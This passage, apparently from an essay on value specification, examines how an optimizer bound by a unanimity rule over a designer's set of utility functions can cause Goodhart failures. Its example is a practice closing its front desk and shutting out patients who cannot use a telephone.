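Adding the missing function may not undo the harm. Suppose the practice moves to C and closes the desk, and the designer adds u3 only after someone complains. Going back to Q would raise u3 from −50 to 4 but lower u1 and u2 from 5 to 4. If C is now the baseline, the unanimity rule forbids reopening the desk. The designer has to reset the baseline as well as revise the set, and even that won't help if the move to C can't be reversed.

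### Errors when no valuation is correct

If λ has one correct value and it is 2.1, the trade at 2.05 makes the outcome worse. If the values are indeterminate, the designer can err only by excluding a valuation that people would accept on reflection or including one they would reject.

Excluding a valuation has a milder effect in this case. Suppose reflection would permit any λ from 1 to 2.1, and the designer allows only 1 to 2. The trade at 2.05 is better on some acceptable valuations and worse on others, so it is unranked. The optimizer has treated an open question as settled, which may be a serious mistake when T is large, but it hasn't made the outcome worse on every acceptable valuation. Excluding valuations can't cause that by itself under the unanimity rule, because any such change would also be worse on the valuations the designer kept, and the rule would still forbid it.

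That protection depends on at least one of the designer's functions being acceptable. If every valuation that survives reflection gives substantial weight to patients who can't use a telephone, then u1, u2 and all their averages are unacceptable. The optimizer can then choose C with unanimous support even though C is worse than Q on every acceptable valuation. This is a Goodhart failure even if the values are incomplete.

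The designer could test a boundary by describing the consequences of the trade at full scale and asking whether someone who refused it would be making a mistake. If nobody can say what the mistake is, there is good reason to include a λ of 2.1. But the answers depend on who takes part, and the optimizer may already have affected that. If the practice closes its front desk and then surveys the patients who book appointments, it will not hear from those who no longer can.
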